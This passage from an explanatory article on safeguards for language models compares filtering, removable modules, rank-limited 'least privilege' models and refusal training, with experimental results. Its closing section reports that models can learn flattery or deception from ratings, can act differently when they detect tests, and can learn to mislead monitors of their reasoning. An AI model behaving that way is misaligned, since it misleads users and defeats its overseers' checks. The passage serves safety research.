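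The enforcer works on weight matrices, the grids of numbers that convert a layer's input into its output. Rauba and colleagues rewrite each chosen matrix as a sum of simple components in a fixed order, and keep only the first *g*:

W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

In each component, the row of numbers *a* measures one combination of the inputs, and the column *b* determines how much of the result goes to each output.

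Suppose a layer takes in two numbers and has two components. The first component adds three times their sum to both outputs. The second subtracts the second number from the first, then adds the result to the first output and subtracts it from the second output. With both components, the inputs (5, 1) give (22, 14), and the inputs (1, 5) give (14, 22). With only the first component, both pairs give (18, 18), so the layer's output no longer shows which number was larger. Rauba and colleagues caution that models spread their computation over many layers, so cutting one layer may not remove an ability.

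Cutting an ordinary model this way ruins it, because it wasn't trained to work with only its first few components. Rauba and colleagues therefore train the model further after splitting the matrices. At each step, they calculate the cross-entropy loss at the highest level and at a random lower one, then adjust the components to reduce both. After this training, performance declines gradually as *g* falls.

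### How much a lower level removes

Rauba and colleagues tested the method on simple puzzles, such as whether a string of letters contains "aba". They compared several rules for choosing *g*. The table shows accuracy on that puzzle, in per cent, followed by the average level used:

| Rule | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Always the highest level | 100 / 896 | 100 / 2,048 |
| Always the lowest level | 78 / 56 | 76 / 128 |
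| One level, chosen in advance to meet an accuracy target | 93 / 299 | 92 / 597 |
| Start at the lowest and step up while the model is unsure | 90 / 178 | 89 / 291 |
| Start at the lowest and jump to the highest if the model is unsure | 90 / 353 | 90 / 859 |

Raising the level gradually gave about 90 per cent accuracy with a fifth or less of the highest level, though hard questions required several passes through the model. A third model, Llama-3.2-1B, still scored 97 per cent at its lowest level, a sixteenth of its highest. A cut that removes much of one model's ability can therefore leave another's almost unchanged, so a low *g* does not prove that a model is safe.

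Raising the level only when the model is unsure lowers the average level used, but it is a poor security rule because it gives the most power to users who ask the hardest questions, including those about pathogens. The allocator could instead cap the level according to the user's role, but in these experiments it used only the prompt.

Lowering *g* throughout a model weakens it at everything. To suppress particular subjects, Rauba and colleagues searched for up to nine cuts to individual matrices in the Qwen model. The search rewarded lower scores on the chosen subjects in a multiple-choice exam, and heavily penalised losses of more than one percentage point on any other subject. They report suppressing chemistry alone, and chemistry and biology together, with little loss in other subjects. This is promising, but the model has only half a billion weights and is far less capable than one that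 could help a chemist.

Another experiment tested whether a cut removes an ability or only hides it. A model trained on a bracket-matching puzzle was told to refuse to answer and write a poem about the moon instead. A probe could still read the correct answer from the model's internal state at levels of 512 and above, but not at 64 and below. This is good evidence that a deep cut across the whole model removes the computation, but it does not show that a few selective cuts remove a model's ability in chemistry.

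Rauba and colleagues concede that clever prompts or further training may recover suppressed abilities. If so, the method only partly answers their objection about repeated attempts. Even if it lowers *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, to 1 in 10,000, an attacker who tries a thousand times still has about a 10 per cent chance of success.

### Published and stolen weights

The full weights of a least-privilege model still hold everything it learned. Anyone who obtains them can set *g* to its maximum, so the method gives no protection once the full weights are released or stolen. The developer could publish a permanently cut version, but how easily someone could restore the missing abilities is an open question.

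Removable modules have the same weakness if the developer leaves them in the file. Roland and colleagues found that turning a module's contribution up from zero to one restored performance on its subject to the level of an ordinary model. But they point out that a developer can delete the modules before publishing. The remaining model is similar to a filtered one, with the same limited resistance to retraining.

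A company that never publishes its weights still has to protect them. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. But they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and they say some of the improvements needed, such as securing hardware supply chains, would probably take years. Stolen weights, like published ones, cannot be recalled, so a developer could not undo a mistake about what the model knows. This is the strongest reason to keep the most dangerous knowledge out of the weights from the start, even for a developer that plans to run the model only on its own computers.

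### What ignorance costs

Filtering does the most harm to users who work near the excluded subject. When Rathi and Radford removed medicine token by token, their models also lost a little knowledge of biology. The losses can spread beyond neighboring subjects. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which filtering out toxic text lowered performance on most kinds of question answering.

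Filters also make more mistakes on some kinds of text than on others. Bengio and colleagues say filtering is difficult partly because the internet contains many languages, content moderation has cultural biases, and whether a text is harmful often depends on its context. A filter that works well on English may therefore remove harmless text or miss harmful text in other languages.

The developer pays for the classifier and any extra training runs. For their best classifier, Rathi and Radford first had to train a small language model on half medical papers and half educational web pages, which included the subject matter they wanted to keep out of the large model. Running such a classifier takes only a small fraction of the computing power used for the main training. Training a separate model for each group of customers costs far more, an expense that removable modules avoid.

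Modules also have drawbacks. Roland and colleagues expect that using them in a commercial model would take significant engineering effort. In a test on children's stories, the researchers increased the number of separable topics from 4 to 20 while keeping the total amount of text on those topics fixed. The model's performance on the remaining stories stayed roughly constant, at the level an ordinary model reached 88 per cent of the way through its training.

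### Must a model know a harm to refuse it?

A model that cannot recognise a dangerous request may answer it badly instead of refusing. Li and colleagues found some support for this concern. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model, on the same 20 billion tokens of clean web text, plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content. The models became better at detecting toxic text as the share of 4chan posts in the training data rose from 0 to 25 per cent.

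Li and colleagues then tried to make the models less toxic. Their main method, steering, finds a direction in the model's internal state that corresponds to toxicity and shifts the state away from it as the model writes. The table compares the model without 4chan data and the one with 10 per cent. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and a higher loss means that the model predicts ordinary text less well:

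| Training data and treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, untreated | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, untreated | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean model. Weak steering made it the less toxic of the two, at almost the same loss. The comparison at full strength overstates its advantage, because strong steering damaged its general ability more than the clean model's.

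Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on few toxic examples stores toxicity in directions that overlap with unrelated concepts, so steering it away from toxicity also disturbs those concepts. With more toxic examples, toxicity gets its own direction.

The 4chan data helped more after some treatments than others. It reduced toxicity on ToxiGen only from 39.3 to 37.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, but from 38.9 to 27.5 after training on pairs of better and worse answers. In 200 attempts to make strongly steered models produce harmful answers, the success rate was 46 per cent for the clean model and 38.5 per cent for the model trained on 4chan data, a difference that could be due to chance. The results also favour toxic data only where the developer controls how the model runs, because someone who downloads the weights can leave out the steering and use the more toxic model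 underneath.

By contrast, Rathi and Radford's best filtered model learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than an unfiltered one. A model can therefore learn to refuse questions about a whole technical subject without knowing that subject, but it probably needs examples of abuse to recognise it, because abuse consists mostly of familiar words.

This difference may also explain the pattern that Bengio and colleagues describe, in which filtering limits harmful abilities better across broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Their evidence on narrower behaviours includes Li's toxicity study, but toxicity is broad too, since people can be abusive about anything. It is hard to filter because, unlike virology, it has no technical vocabulary or literature of its own.

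Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, propose a compromise for such behaviours. They argue that a model trained only on safe text never learns to steer a conversation away from unsafe text. Their method keeps the unsafe opening of a document and has a stronger model rewrite the next 128 tokens safely. The model being trained learns from these rewrites and, later, from whichever of its own attempts a judge model scores highest. After further training with this method, an ordinarily pretrained model with 1.4 billion weights scored 18.5 per cent better on safety, in relative terms, than one that continued with the standard method. That figure reflects every part of the method, including help from stronger models, so it is only weak evidence that keeping the unsafe openings caused the improvement. The method also suits virology poorly, because the openings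 themselves could teach the hazardous material.

### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | What the developer must know in advance | What survives release of the weights | Can the developer reverse it? | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The hazardous subjects, before training | The gap in knowledge, until someone retrains the model | Only by training on the missing material | Specialists who need the subject; the developer, for classifiers and extra runs |
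| Removable modules | The hazardous subjects, before training, though some labels can be missing | The same gap, if the developer deletes the modules first | Yes, while the developer keeps the modules | The developer, through more complex training |
| Limited reach | Which abilities to suppress and who may use them, before each use | Nothing | Yes, for every request | Users whom the system wrongly restricts; the developer, for retraining and extra passes |
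| Refusal training | Which requests to refuse, before deployment | Little, since others can train the refusals away | Yes, with further training | Users whom the model wrongly refuses; the public, when an attack succeeds |

A developer planning to publish a model's weights can rely only on the first two approaches, and only to the extent that they resist retraining. If the model stays on the developer's servers, access limits become much more attractive, especially for cybersecurity, where many customers have a good reason to use the dangerous knowledge. Filtering makes more sense for a small body of knowledge that almost no customer needs, such as how to make a pathogen more transmissible.

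Developers can also combine these approaches. A company could filter out that small body of knowledge, keep general virology in a module for approved laboratories, and train the model to refuse other harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues call such layering "defence-in-depth" and consider it potentially necessary because no single safeguard is reliable.

Rauba and colleagues warn that someone could also use limited reach and removable modules for hidden censorship, or to give some groups a worse model than others. Users may not be able to tell whether a poor answer comes from a gap in the model's knowledge or from a developer's restriction. Publishing the access rules would reduce this problem, and so would letting users appeal restrictions.

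### Deception and power-seeking

Filtering out a subject doesn't remove deception or power-seeking, because neither depends on a particular body of knowledge. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers commonly reward models for answers that people rate highly, and that taking this too far can make models deceptive or flattering. In their example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku with the wrong number of syllables, and the model praises it. A model could learn that praise earns better ratings than criticism even if it had never read about lying.

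Removing text about deception might even do harm. If deception resembles toxicity in this respect, a model that has read little about it would be worse at recognising a scam aimed at its user. This has not been established, since Li and colleagues studied only toxicity.

Refusal training is not a reliable solution either. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) state in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that training on human feedback and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is less informative. Developers can monitor a model's written reasoning or internal state for signs of deception, but current monitors are unreliable. Training a model to write harmless-looking reasoning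 can also teach it to mislead the monitor.

Developers can still limit what a model can do, which is how Saltzer and Schroeder first applied least privilege to programs. A system that pays a company's invoices could prepare every payment but need a person's approval for large ones. This would make it hard for the system to steal much money, whatever its knowledge or goals. Bengio and colleagues consider such restrictions effective, but note that they prevent some useful work, that people tend to trust automated systems too much, and that some decisions happen too fast for a person to check.
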